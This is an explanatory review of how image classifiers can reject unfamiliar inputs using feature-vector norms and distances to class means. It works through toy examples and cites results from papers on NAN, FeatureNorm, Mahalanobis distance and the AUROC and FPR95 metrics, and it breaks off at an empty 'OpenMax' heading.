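# Feature magnitude and class-mean distance as signals for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

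## Activation vectors, class means and the decision to reject

An image classifier normally assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. Rejection adds the answer "unknown" and a rule for when to give it. Two such rules use the values in a hidden layer of the network. One uses how large the values are, and the other uses how far they lie from the values that each known class typically produces. Researchers have tested these rules mostly on photographs and handwritten digits, and to a lesser extent on malware, where new families keep appearing after training ends.

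In *MMF*, Jia and Chan (2020) trained a network on six randomly chosen digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, and kept the other four for the test. Suppose the six are 0 to 5 and the test image is a 7. The network has only six outputs, one for each digit it has learned, so it has to label the 7 as one of those digits, perhaps a 1.

### Why softmax cannot answer "none of these"

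Near its end the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit ℓₖ for class k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The six probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves none for a seventh possibility. A 7 won't necessarily produce six roughly equal probabilities of about 17% each, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. If one logit is 4 and the other five are 0, the top class gets 92%. Subtracting 10 from all six logits doesn't change that. An input that scores badly on every class, but slightly less badly on one, can therefore get the same confident answer as a clean, familiar digit.

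*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on all ten MNIST digits gave an average top probability of 91% for random noise and 92% for images of typeface characters. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, almost always give high confidence for inputs far enough from the training data.

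Softmax probabilities can still help with rejection. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, a randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report a corresponding figure of 75% to 99% across datasets and network designs, and find that methods built specifically to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They also note that the proof by Hein and colleagues moves an input "far" away by multiplying it by a large number. An unfamiliar photograph, however, has pixel values in the ordinary range.

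So a threshold on the top probability is a serious baseline. The objection to it, from Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, is that it rejects uncertain predictions, and only a small fraction of unknown inputs come out uncertain. In one of their examples a network assigns a picture of rocks to the class "baseball". Adding an "other" class to the list helps only so far, they argue, because no training set can contain examples of everything else in the world. (How well an "other" class does with carefully chosen examples is a question about training.)

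### What the hidden layer contains

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The last hidden layer, just before the logits, usually matters most for rejection.

The value of one unit in the chosen layer, for a given input, is a feature. All the features of one input together form its activation vector, z. The logits follow from z by a weighted sum, ℓₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ, where training sets the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. Averaging the activation vectors of the Nₖ training inputs of class k gives that class's mean activation vector, or class mean:

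μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ z, summed over the training inputs of class k

The terms "activation vector" and "class mean" do not always refer to the same layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) computes class means from the last hidden layer, as above. Bendale and Boult call the logits the "activation vector" and average them only over training inputs that the network classified correctly.

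Size has two meanings too, and the confusion is worse because the same word covers both. The magnitude of a single feature is its absolute value, |zᵢ|. The feature norm is the length of the whole vector:

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … )

Jia and Chan use "magnitude" for the size of a single feature. In the mean vector of one of their six digits, for example, the largest magnitude is 1.8 and the smallest is 0.13. But *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) and *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) use "feature magnitude" for the length of the entire vector. The two quantities can move in opposite directions, because one feature can grow while the others shrink enough to shorten the vector. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*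 (2025) distinguishes the length of the feature vector, called the feature norm, from the logit norm, which is the length of the vector of logits. The safest terms are "feature magnitude" for one feature and "feature norm" for the length of the vector.

### The two signals

The size signal rejects an input whose activation vector is too short:

reject if ‖z‖ < τ

The distance signal rejects an input whose activation vector is too far from every class mean, which is the same as being too far from the nearest one:

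reject if minₖ ‖z − μₖ‖ > δ

Here τ and δ are thresholds, which in practice come from data. Jia and Chan, for example, set theirs from the distances of the training inputs.

A toy network has three features and two known classes, A and B, whose class means are (7, 0, 1) and (0, 8, 1). Both thresholds are 5.

| Input | Activation vector | Norm | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
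| Known | (6, 2, 3) | 7.0 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 2, 2) | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

The known input has norm √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7, above the threshold. Its difference from the mean of A is (−1, 2, 2), which has length 3, so the distance rule also accepts it, and class A is the natural label. The unfamiliar input has norm √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and is 6.2 away from the nearest class mean, that of B, so both rules reject it.

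The size test and the distance test can disagree. An input with feature vector (5, 5, 1) has a norm of 7.1, which is large enough to pass the size test, but it fails the distance test because it lies 5.4 from the nearest class mean. The norm is the distance from the origin, so the size test rejects inputs too close to the origin, while the distance test rejects inputs too far from every class mean.

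Feature magnitude and class-mean distance could each help identify unfamiliar inputs because training tunes the units to patterns that distinguish the known classes. Pearce and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar input will mostly lack those patterns, which weakens the activations, or show them in odd combinations, which produces unusual arrangements of activations.

The distance rule needs a threshold to reject inputs. Without one, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean is as closed as softmax. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) point out in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that such a classifier assigns its labels to an unlimited region of space, so an input a thousand units from anything in the training set still gets the label of the class with the nearest mean.

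### Two tasks with overlapping names

Open set recognition is the task of correctly classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting the rest. Van den Bergh and colleagues write this as a single rule that outputs the predicted class if the input's score reaches the threshold and "unknown" otherwise. An out-of-distribution detector only accepts or rejects inputs. If the digit network accepts a 3 but labels it 5, that is an error in open set recognition but not in out-of-distribution detection, because 3 is a known digit. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore report a correct classification rate, in which a known input counts as correct only if the system both accepts it and classifies it correctly.

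Researchers do not always keep to this division. Mahdavi and Carvalho count some pure detectors as open set recognition, and *OpenOOD*, a benchmark suite by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), treats open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as interchangeable except in how researchers test them. To test open set recognition, researchers usually split the classes of one dataset, as in the six-and-four split of MNIST. For out-of-distribution detection, they usually keep one dataset whole and take the unfamiliar inputs from others.

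Wang and colleagues separate semantic shift, where the class is new, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the images look different. The difference in testing between the two fields matters because pictures from another dataset often involve both shifts, so a detector may score well merely because the style or resolution changed. A blurry photograph of a dog differs from the training images, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, hold that a dog classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Even so, when Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks, those that did well on one task tended to do well on both, so evidence from either field is relevant to both signals.

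### Near and far

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar inputs resemble the known ones. Inputs are called near if they resemble the known ones and far if they plainly do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as the near group and digits, textures and scenes as the far group. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues put typeface characters and pictures of clothing in the near group, though a handwritten digit left out of training, such as 7, would surely be nearer than either.

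Resemblance is harder to judge by eye with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the unfamiliar datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but "near" then partly means "hard to detect", so poor results on the near group cannot independently show that resemblance causes the difficulty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this circularity by measuring the distance between datasets with CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in a common space, and sorting them into near, middle and far groups. SVHN, a set of street-view house numbers, is in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR images but in the far group for one trained on Tiny ImageNet, so the label depends on both the training dataset and the unfamiliar one.

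### Measuring a rejector

Any number that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs can serve as an outlier score. The distance to the nearest class mean can be used as is, but the norm must be negated because it tends to be smaller for unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose ten test inputs, five known (K) and five unfamiliar (U), have these outlier scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
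|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | K | K | K | K | U | U | K | U | U | U |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random known one. Five unfamiliar and five known inputs make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar input scores higher in all but two, where the known input scoring 7 is paired with the unfamiliar inputs scoring 5 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

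FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept at least 95% of known inputs. With only five known inputs, that means accepting all five, so the threshold must accept every score up to 7. This includes the unfamiliar inputs that score 5 and 6, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

Both figures describe the same ten scores, but an AUROC of 0.92 sounds much better than accepting two in five unfamiliar inputs. The gap also appears on real data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax probabilities, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the unfamiliar data. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9%, yet the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 50.9% of the SVHN images.

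Papers also differ in which inputs they count as positive when they report the false positive rate (FPR). If known inputs are positive, a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the system accepts, and the toy list gives 40% as above. If unfamiliar inputs are positive, a false positive is a known input that the system rejects. The threshold must then reject 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, which in the toy list means rejecting everything from 5 upwards. This also rejects one of the five known inputs, the one at 7, so "FPR95" is 20%.

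Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score does not change AUROC, because every pairwise comparison has the same result. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that different papers can report different metrics under the name FPR95.

Papers still disagree about whether known or unfamiliar inputs count as positive. The paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), treats known inputs as positive, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). OpenOOD treated known inputs as positive in its 2022 version and unfamiliar ones as positive in its 2023 version. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, mixes the two conventions by treating unfamiliar inputs as positive but setting the threshold so that 95% of known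 inputs are identified correctly. Taken literally, this would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every detector, so the reported rate is presumably the share of unfamiliar images accepted as known.

Jia and Chan count unknown inputs as positive, which suits their malware application. When they report results at false positive rates of up to 10%, at most one in ten samples from familiar malware families is flagged as new.

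## Scoring an input by the size of its features

Rejecting inputs with short activation vectors works only if unfamiliar inputs have shorter vectors than known ones. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers repeatedly found this pattern in image classifiers and proposed several explanations. Measurements from 2025 on newer networks show that ordinary photographs of unknown classes often have longer vectors than known inputs. The older explanations are still useful because each depends on conditions that only some networks meet.

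### Why training lengthens the vectors of known inputs

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss. The loss for a classifier is usually cross-entropy, which for an input of class y is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class.

In a network with three classes, an input of class 1 with logits (2, 0, 0) gets a probability of 0.79 for the correct class and a loss of about 0.24. If the constants bₖ are zero, doubling the length of z without changing its direction doubles the logits to (4, 0, 0). The probability rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to about 0.04, although the predicted class stays the same. Tripling the original length would reduce the loss to about 0.005. The loss never reaches zero, so making z longer always reduces it a little more.

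Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, make the same point by writing each logit, without its constant, as a product:

ℓₖ = ‖z‖ ‖wₖ‖ cos θₖ

Here θₖ is the angle between z and the weights of class k. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the probability of the correct class towards 1. Once the angles are about right, the main way to raise this probability further is to lengthen z or the weights.

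Length helps only when the network already leans towards the correct class. If class 2 were correct in the example, doubling z would raise the loss from 2.24 to 4.04. In general, if training starts to multiply all the logits by a common factor s, the loss changes at the rate

dL/ds = Σⱼ pⱼ ℓⱼ − ℓ_y

This is negative whenever the correct class's logit is above the probability-weighted average of all the logits. When an input is classified correctly, that logit is the largest, so it is always above the average.

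An unseen class never enters the loss, so no such pressure acts on it. But nothing pushes its vectors to be short either, and the same weights compute the features of every input. If training simply doubled all the weights leading into the last hidden layer, the vectors of unfamiliar inputs would grow along with the rest. The argument therefore explains why known inputs have long vectors and leaves open why other inputs should have shorter ones. (Objectosphere, a loss function from 2018, closes this gap by shrinking the vectors of sample unfamiliar images during training.)

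*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can make feature norms fall overall during training. The norms fell in the paper's network, yet the gap between known and unfamiliar inputs was still obvious, so absolute growth can't be what creates the gap. A weaker version of the argument is still possible, in which cross-entropy counteracts this shrinkage for known inputs, but it would have to explain why the effect doesn't extend equally to unfamiliar ones.

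### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues' own explanation is that the norm is itself a classifier's confidence. Their argument relies on how ReLU and similar units behave. For any one input, each ReLU unit either passes on its incoming sum unchanged or replaces it with zero. For a fixed set of zeroed units, everything after the chosen layer reduces to a single matrix C, and the logits are C times z. This matrix varies with the input, except at the last hidden layer, where it is the output weight matrix.

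Next, replace every positive entry of C with +1 and every other entry with −1. The result is a cruder classifier, whose score for class k is

hₖ = Σᵢ bₖᵢ zᵢ

where each bₖᵢ is +1 or −1. This adds up the features that count for class k and subtracts those that count against it. The score can never exceed the sum of all the absolute values, known as the L1 norm:

‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + |z₂| + …

The hidden classifier's score for a class equals the L1 norm of the input's features when every active feature counts toward that class. If training produces this condition, the feature norm of a known input is the classifier's highest score, or maximum logit.

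A toy layer with four features shows both the idea and its weak point. Features 1 and 3 count for class A and against class B, and features 2 and 4 do the reverse.

| Input | Activation vector | Score for A | Score for B | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, class A | (5, 0, 3, 0) | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar, weak | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar, mixed | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 12 |

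For the known input, the norm and the winning score are both 8. The weak unfamiliar input has a low score and a low norm, as the theory requires. The mixed unfamiliar input has the largest norm of the three, even though the classifier is not confident in either class.

The theory needs two assumptions to rule out cases like the mixed input. One is that training has aligned each known input's active features with the pattern of its class. Where alignment is imperfect, Park and colleagues prove a bound on the gap:

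0 ≤ ‖z‖₁ − hₖ ≤ maxᵢ|zᵢ| × Σᵢ |sign(zᵢ) − bₖᵢ|

The sign here is +1 for an active feature and −1 for an inactive one, so the sum on the right grows with every mismatch. In a test on a network with five fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the mismatches and the gap both shrank during training, and the hidden classifiers became more accurate.

The other assumption is that unfamiliar inputs get low enough scores from the hidden classifier. Park and colleagues take this from earlier theory about classifier confidence, which has its own regularity conditions. But the left side of the bound only guarantees that the norm is at least as large as the score, so a low score does not by itself make the vector short. The input would also have to be nearly aligned with some class, and nothing in training causes this alignment for unfamiliar inputs.

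If the norm is a confidence, it shouldn't matter much what the classes are, as long as the network has to tell inputs apart. Park and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under five labelling schemes:

- the real classes
- a separate label for every image
- a separate label for every image, shared with altered copies of it
- one of two labels at random
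- the same label for everything

The norm separated unfamiliar images from the training images under every scheme except the single label, even with random labels. For test images from CIFAR-10, however, the separation held only where images with the same label had something in common, as the real classes and the altered copies do. With random labels, the network had in effect memorised its training images, which helped little with new photographs of the same kinds of object.

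### Units that switch off

A known input's score in the hidden classifier can rise because the features that count for its class grow or because the features that count against it shrink. ReLU stops the shrinking at zero, so inactive units add nothing to the norm. Two inputs whose active features have the same sum get the same L1 norm, even if one has 100 inactive units and the other 400. Park and colleagues found that more units are inactive for known inputs than for unfamiliar ones, so the plain norm omits useful information.

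Their negative-aware norm, or NAN, puts it back by dividing by the number of active features, ‖z‖₀:

NAN(z) = ‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₀

With ReLU features, NAN is the average of the positive features. In the toy table, it is 4 for the known input, 1 for the weak input and 3 for the mixed input. The mixed input has the largest plain norm, but a NAN threshold between 3 and 4 rejects it.

Park and colleagues tested NAN on ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, with ImageNet as the known data. The unfamiliar images were plants, textures and two sets of scenes. These are the averages, in per cent:

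| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 86.9 | 50.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.2 | 46.3 |
| L1 norm alone | 58.0 | 95.2 |
| NAN | 92.3 | 31.6 |

On ImageNet, the plain L1 norm surprisingly had an FPR95 of 95%, the same as a random score. Almost all of NAN's success there comes from counting the active units. On CIFAR-10 the plain norm did much better, with an AUROC of 92.4%, and NAN raised this to 94.9%.

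The ImageNet figure may be poor partly because this ResNet-50 was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the feature vectors of same-class images together and usually compares only their directions. If so, training would not have pushed the vectors to grow longer, as cross-entropy does, and the figure would be weaker evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

NAN has a weakness that follows from the theory. On the texture images, its FPR95 was 43.5%, against 15.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. Park and colleagues attribute this to NAN being a form of classifier confidence, which can be too high for inputs far from the training data. They suggest combining the two signals by dividing a distance score by NAN. Doing this with one distance score lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet to 27.5%, better than either score alone.

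NAN needs no class labels, so it also works with networks trained without them. On a ResNet-50 trained only to tell individual ImageNet images apart, it had an average AUROC of 87.6%. Park and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer from 8 to 4,096 units on CIFAR-10 and found that wider layers tended to give better detection, perhaps because they have more units to switch off.

### Familiar features that fail to appear

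The hidden-classifier theory explains little about what the features respond to. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) address this question in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* by studying the maximum logit, a common outlier score that is low when no class has a high raw score. They argue that it works mainly because an unfamiliar image lacks the features the network has learned, and much less because the network detects anything new in the image. A network that has learned to detect wings, wheels and leaves may have no unit for an accordion, so an accordion would score low only because those learned features are missing.

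On this view, short vectors and low logits have the same cause. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10, held out the other four, and counted how many features of each image exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 1, images of known classes averaged about 10 such features and images of held-out classes about 6. The held-out classes had fewer at every threshold except the lowest. That exception may reconcile the result with Park and colleagues' finding that known inputs have *fewer* active units. If so, a known input has a few strong features and many inactive ones, while an unfamiliar input has more weakly active ones.

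Fewer strong features could still be a matter of background, if the held-out classes tend to appear against different scenery. To check that the missing features belong to the object, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that comes with the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, trains and aeroplanes, and held out seven others, including cats, buses and sofas. The experiment then went as follows:

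1. Blur the object heavily in each image of a known class, and leave the background sharp.
2. Record how much each feature changes. A feature that changes must depend at least partly on the object.
3. Average the change over the images of each class. A feature that drops by more than 0.02 is a presence feature, and one that rises by more than 0.02 is an absence feature.
4. Note whether the feature's weight for that class is positive or negative.
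5. For each image of a held-out class, compute how far each feature's contribution to the top logit, wₖᵢ zᵢ, falls short of its average for known images.

If the hypothesis is right, most of the shortfall should come from two of the four kinds of feature. They are the presence features with positive weights, which an image of the class normally switches on, and the absence features with negative weights, which it normally keeps low. For the held-out image with the lowest maximum logit, the shortfalls were:

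| Kind of feature | Weight for the class | Shortfall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Positive | 6.23 |
| Absence | Negative | 1.11 |
| Presence | Negative | 0.13 |
| Absence | Positive | 0.05 |

Presence features with positive weights account for 83% of the total. They also explain nearly all the variation in the score across all 857 held-out images. In the images that were hardest to reject, the objects activated the familiar features more strongly than typical known objects did, rather than less strongly.

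This is good evidence about where the signal comes from, but blurring leaves the edge of the object in place, so it can miss features that respond only to an outline. The maximum logit also had an AUROC of only 0.67 on these photographs, so the hypothesis explains a score that often failed in this experiment.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested the prediction that, if the score depends on familiar features, training on extra classes should sharpen those features and improve rejection. They picked 10 known and 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 and used the other 80 as extra training material. Although the score left out the logits of the 80 extra classes, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Many features became more specialised, and their average value rose from 0.34 to 0.51, but the unknown classes still produced fewer strong features. The prediction held, but this isn't a very strong test,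 because nine times as many classes also means far more training images, and most theories of rejection would predict that more images help.

A sharper prediction was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses separate weights for each class. The Mahalanobis distance uses one scale for all classes, so a feature that is irrelevant to a class still counts towards the distance from it. On the six-and-four split of CIFAR-10, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.597. On ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes and the harder of two sets of unknown ones, the figures were 0.732 and 0.515. The hypothesis also predicts specific failures, such as when something hides most of a familiar object.

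The norm is a coarser measure of familiarity than the maximum logit because it combines all the features, regardless of class. A picture with the wheels of one known class and the windows of another, like the mixed input in the toy table, could have a large norm without fitting either class well.

### Which norm and which layer

The choice of norm can change which of two inputs looks more familiar. The Euclidean norm (L2) is 5 for the vector (5, 0, 0) and about 3.5 for (2, 2, 2), but the L1 norm is 5 for the first and 6 for the second, which reverses their order. L2 squares the features, which gives extra weight to a few large ones, while L1 simply adds their sizes, so many moderate features can count as much as a few large ones. Park and colleagues' theory is about L1. If Dietterich and Guyer are right that known inputs stand out by a handful of strong features, L2 might work better. NAN,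 which averages over the active features, also favours a few strong ones.

Zhu and He (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Subspace Projection of High-Dimensional Features*, report results for the L2 norm on its own. They trained DenseNet, a convolutional network, with a loss that draws each class towards a fixed, evenly spaced centre, so their results don't transfer directly to ordinary cross-entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the norm had an AUROC of 95% to 97% against three sets of unfamiliar photographs. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC against the same sets was 77% to 79%, and its FPR95 was between 87% and 90%. Zhu and He attribute the drop to the larger number of classes, which they think makes the network worse at extracting features. They address this by combining the norm with several angles.

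The drop fits with Park and colleagues' results, where the plain L1 norm fell from 92.4% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to 58.0% on the thousand classes of ImageNet. But norms don't always do poorly with many classes, because Yu and colleagues got good results from one on ImageNet with a suitable network and layer.

The sources disagree on which layer to use. Park and colleagues recommend the last hidden layer because detection improved with depth in their networks. They link this to the variety of on-and-off patterns, which training increased most in the deeper layers. Yu and colleagues found that a network's last block (a small group of layers) can be a poor choice. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images activated the last block strongly, and their norms overlapped with those of known images, but the norms one block earlier made the two easy to tell apart.

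### Choosing a block with shuffled images

Nobody knows before deployment what the unfamiliar images will be, so Yu and colleagues find the best block by trying each one on substitutes made from the training images. They cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the nine pieces, which keeps the colours and textures much the same but breaks up the object.

They also need a norm for convolutional blocks, whose output is a stack of grids, called channels. For each channel they set the negative values to zero, square the rest, add them up and take the square root. The average over all the channels is the score, which they call FeatureNorm. The selection then has four steps:

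1. Compute the FeatureNorm of every training image at every block.
2. Do the same for the shuffled version of each image.
3. At each block, divide the norm of each original by the norm of its shuffled version, and average these ratios over all the training images.
4. Choose the block with the highest average ratio.

Suppose a typical image has a norm of 12 at the last block and 10 after shuffling, a ratio of 1.2. One block earlier, the norms are 6 and 3, a ratio of 2. The method picks the earlier block because its ratio is higher, even though its norms are smaller. It then scores each input by its FeatureNorm at that block, usually with a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs.

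The method picked the second-to-last block for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wide variant of ResNet. It picked the third-to-last block for the small network VGG11, and the last block for the larger VGG16 and for MobileNetV3, a network for phones. For each of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10, it picked the same block in all five repetitions.

Yu and colleagues compared the result with five scores based on the network's output. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent.

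| Network | Known data | FeatureNorm | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 13.5 | 28.7 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 46.5 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 27.6 | 53.5 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 35.6 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 35.5 | 31.4 |

These averages combine very different results for different kinds of image. With ResNet-18, FeatureNorm wrongly accepted 7% of the house numbers in SVHN but 63% of the scenes in Places365, where the best of the other scores accepted 44%. Yu and colleagues explain this by the visual complexity of the images. Plain images, such as house numbers, activate most blocks only weakly. Busy images activate the early blocks strongly, because those blocks respond to edges, and the norm falls only in deeper blocks that respond to whole objects. So the norm partly measures how visually complex an image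 is. Low-quality images of known classes also got low norms, so a threshold on the norm would wrongly reject them.

Yu and colleagues attribute the ResNet results to the order of operations in each block. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages from the training data, comes after each convolution, and they argue that this inflates the values for unfamiliar images, especially busy ones. When they rebuilt ResNet-18 with the normalisation before the convolution, the average FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. FPR95 fell from 63% to 49% on Places365 but rose from 31% to 37% on textures. Zhu and He removed the batch normalisation and the ReLU in front of their fully connected layer because they found that the two together pushed the features of known and unfamiliar images closer to each other.

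A better norm can also improve other scores. Since each logit contains ‖z‖ as a factor, Yu and colleagues replaced that factor with the norm from the selected block and computed the usual scores from the new logits. For ODIN on ResNet-18, this cut the FPR95 from 29.1% to 16.0%. So the last block's angles were still useful in this case, even though its norm was misleading.

### Natural images with longer vectors

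All of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and small fully connected ones, many of them trained on CIFAR-10. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied a range of more recent ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and models pretrained on larger datasets. For unfamiliar images they used NINCO, a set of photographs screened to exclude anything from an ImageNet class. These photographs tended to have *larger* norms than the ImageNet ones, with or without the extra pretraining. Noise and other synthetic images tended to have smaller norms.

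For networks like these, a rule that rejects short vectors does worse than guessing on natural photographs. Rejecting long vectors instead would help with the photographs but let in the noise. Rejecting both very short and very long vectors is possible in principle, but it would also reject some known images at both extremes.

The norms of the known images are a problem too. In most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, norms varied strongly from one ImageNet class to another and also within a class. A single threshold on the norm would then reject many images of some known classes and hardly any of others. (For distance scores their answer, Mahalanobis++, is to discard the norm and keep only the direction.)

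Müller and Hein write that Park and colleagues' observations rest mostly on simple networks and strong over-training, meaning training that continues long after there is little left to learn. This is plausible, since cross-entropy keeps lengthening the vectors of correctly classified images for as long as training lasts. But Müller and Hein's measurements only show where the pattern fails. They don't isolate the cause, because the trained networks they compare differ in design, training data and training method all at once. Müller and Hein add that scores based on the norm may need special training, and some researchers do train with normalised features for this purpose.

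The cross-entropy argument still gives a reason to expect long vectors for known inputs, but no reason to expect short ones for unfamiliar inputs. In a network with a thousand varied classes, a photograph of something new may well share enough patterns with the known classes to have a long vector too.

Park and colleagues' algebra linking the norm to a hidden classifier still holds for the networks it covers, but their inference that unfamiliar inputs have shorter feature vectors does not hold for natural photographs in these newer networks. Müller and Hein count NAN among the scores whose basic assumption fails. That doesn't settle how well NAN would do on NINCO, because NAN also depends on the number of active units, which accounted for nearly all of its performance on Park and colleagues' ImageNet network.

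The familiarity hypothesis explains the maximum logit better than it explains the norm. Averaged over the 44 networks in Müller and Hein's main comparison, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 55% on the NINCO photographs. This is poor, but far below the 95% expected of a useless score, so many of these photographs seem to lack familiar features for the best-fitting class even when the whole vector is long. Noise images also fit the hypothesis, because they contain little that any unit has learned to detect. The prediction about the Mahalanobis distance has not held in general. Over five sets of unfamiliar images, the unmodified distance had an average FPR95 of 42.5% in the same 44 networks, compared with 49.0% for the maximum logit.

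Anyone using the norm on a new network therefore has to check whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have larger norms, using real photographs of classes the network was never trained on. Shuffled images can only show whether a block responds more to whole objects than to scattered pieces, and the unfamiliar photographs in NINCO also contain whole objects.

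## Scoring an input by its distance from the class means

A magnitude test accepts an unfamiliar photograph if its activation vector is long, but a distance test can still reject it if the vector is far from every class mean. Unlike the magnitude test, the distance test needs class labels for the training inputs.

### The nearest-class-mean procedure

The first three steps happen once, after training, and the other three happen for each new input:

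1. Choose a layer, usually the last hidden one.
2. Run every training input through the network and record its activation vector.
3. Average the vectors of each class to get the class means.
4. Compute the activation vector z of the new input.
5. Measure the distance from z to every class mean. The smallest distance is the outlier score.
6. Reject the input if the score is above the threshold. Otherwise give it a label.

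Jia and Chan use the label of the nearest class mean, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training inputs' own scores. Another option is to keep the label that softmax gives. Multiplying out the squared distance shows how the two labels are related:

‖z − μₖ‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖μₖ‖² − 2 z · μₖ

In the squared distance ‖z − μₖ‖², the term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one that maximizes z · μₖ − ½‖μₖ‖². This has the same form as a logit, with the class mean as the weights and −½‖μₖ‖² as the constant. The label of the nearest mean therefore tends to agree with the classifier's label when the trained weights resemble the class means. Although ‖z‖² doesn't affect the label, it does affect the distance and therefore the decision to reject.

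The procedure needs little storage. A network with 1,000 classes and 2,000 features requires two million stored numbers, however many training images there were. But a single mean describes a class well only if the class forms one cluster. Suppose a network maps buses seen from the front to the vector (6, 0) and buses seen from the side to (0, 6). Their mean is (3, 3), which is about 4.2 away from every bus, so an unfamiliar input at (3, 3) would get a better score than any bus.

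Bendale and Boult considered whether one mean can represent a class such as sharks, where a side view looks quite different from a view of open jaws. They argue that one mean is enough if the network has learned to recognise an object from any angle, and they leave multiple means per class to future work.

The distance itself poses two other difficulties. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that Euclidean distances can become ambiguous when there are many features, because all points tend to look about equally far apart. It adds that researchers often prefer the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the variation of the features. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that unfamiliar inputs from the same domain as the training data, which differ only in their class, tend to stay close to the training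 data in feature space. Where their distances overlap with those of familiar inputs, no threshold can separate the two.

### OpenMax

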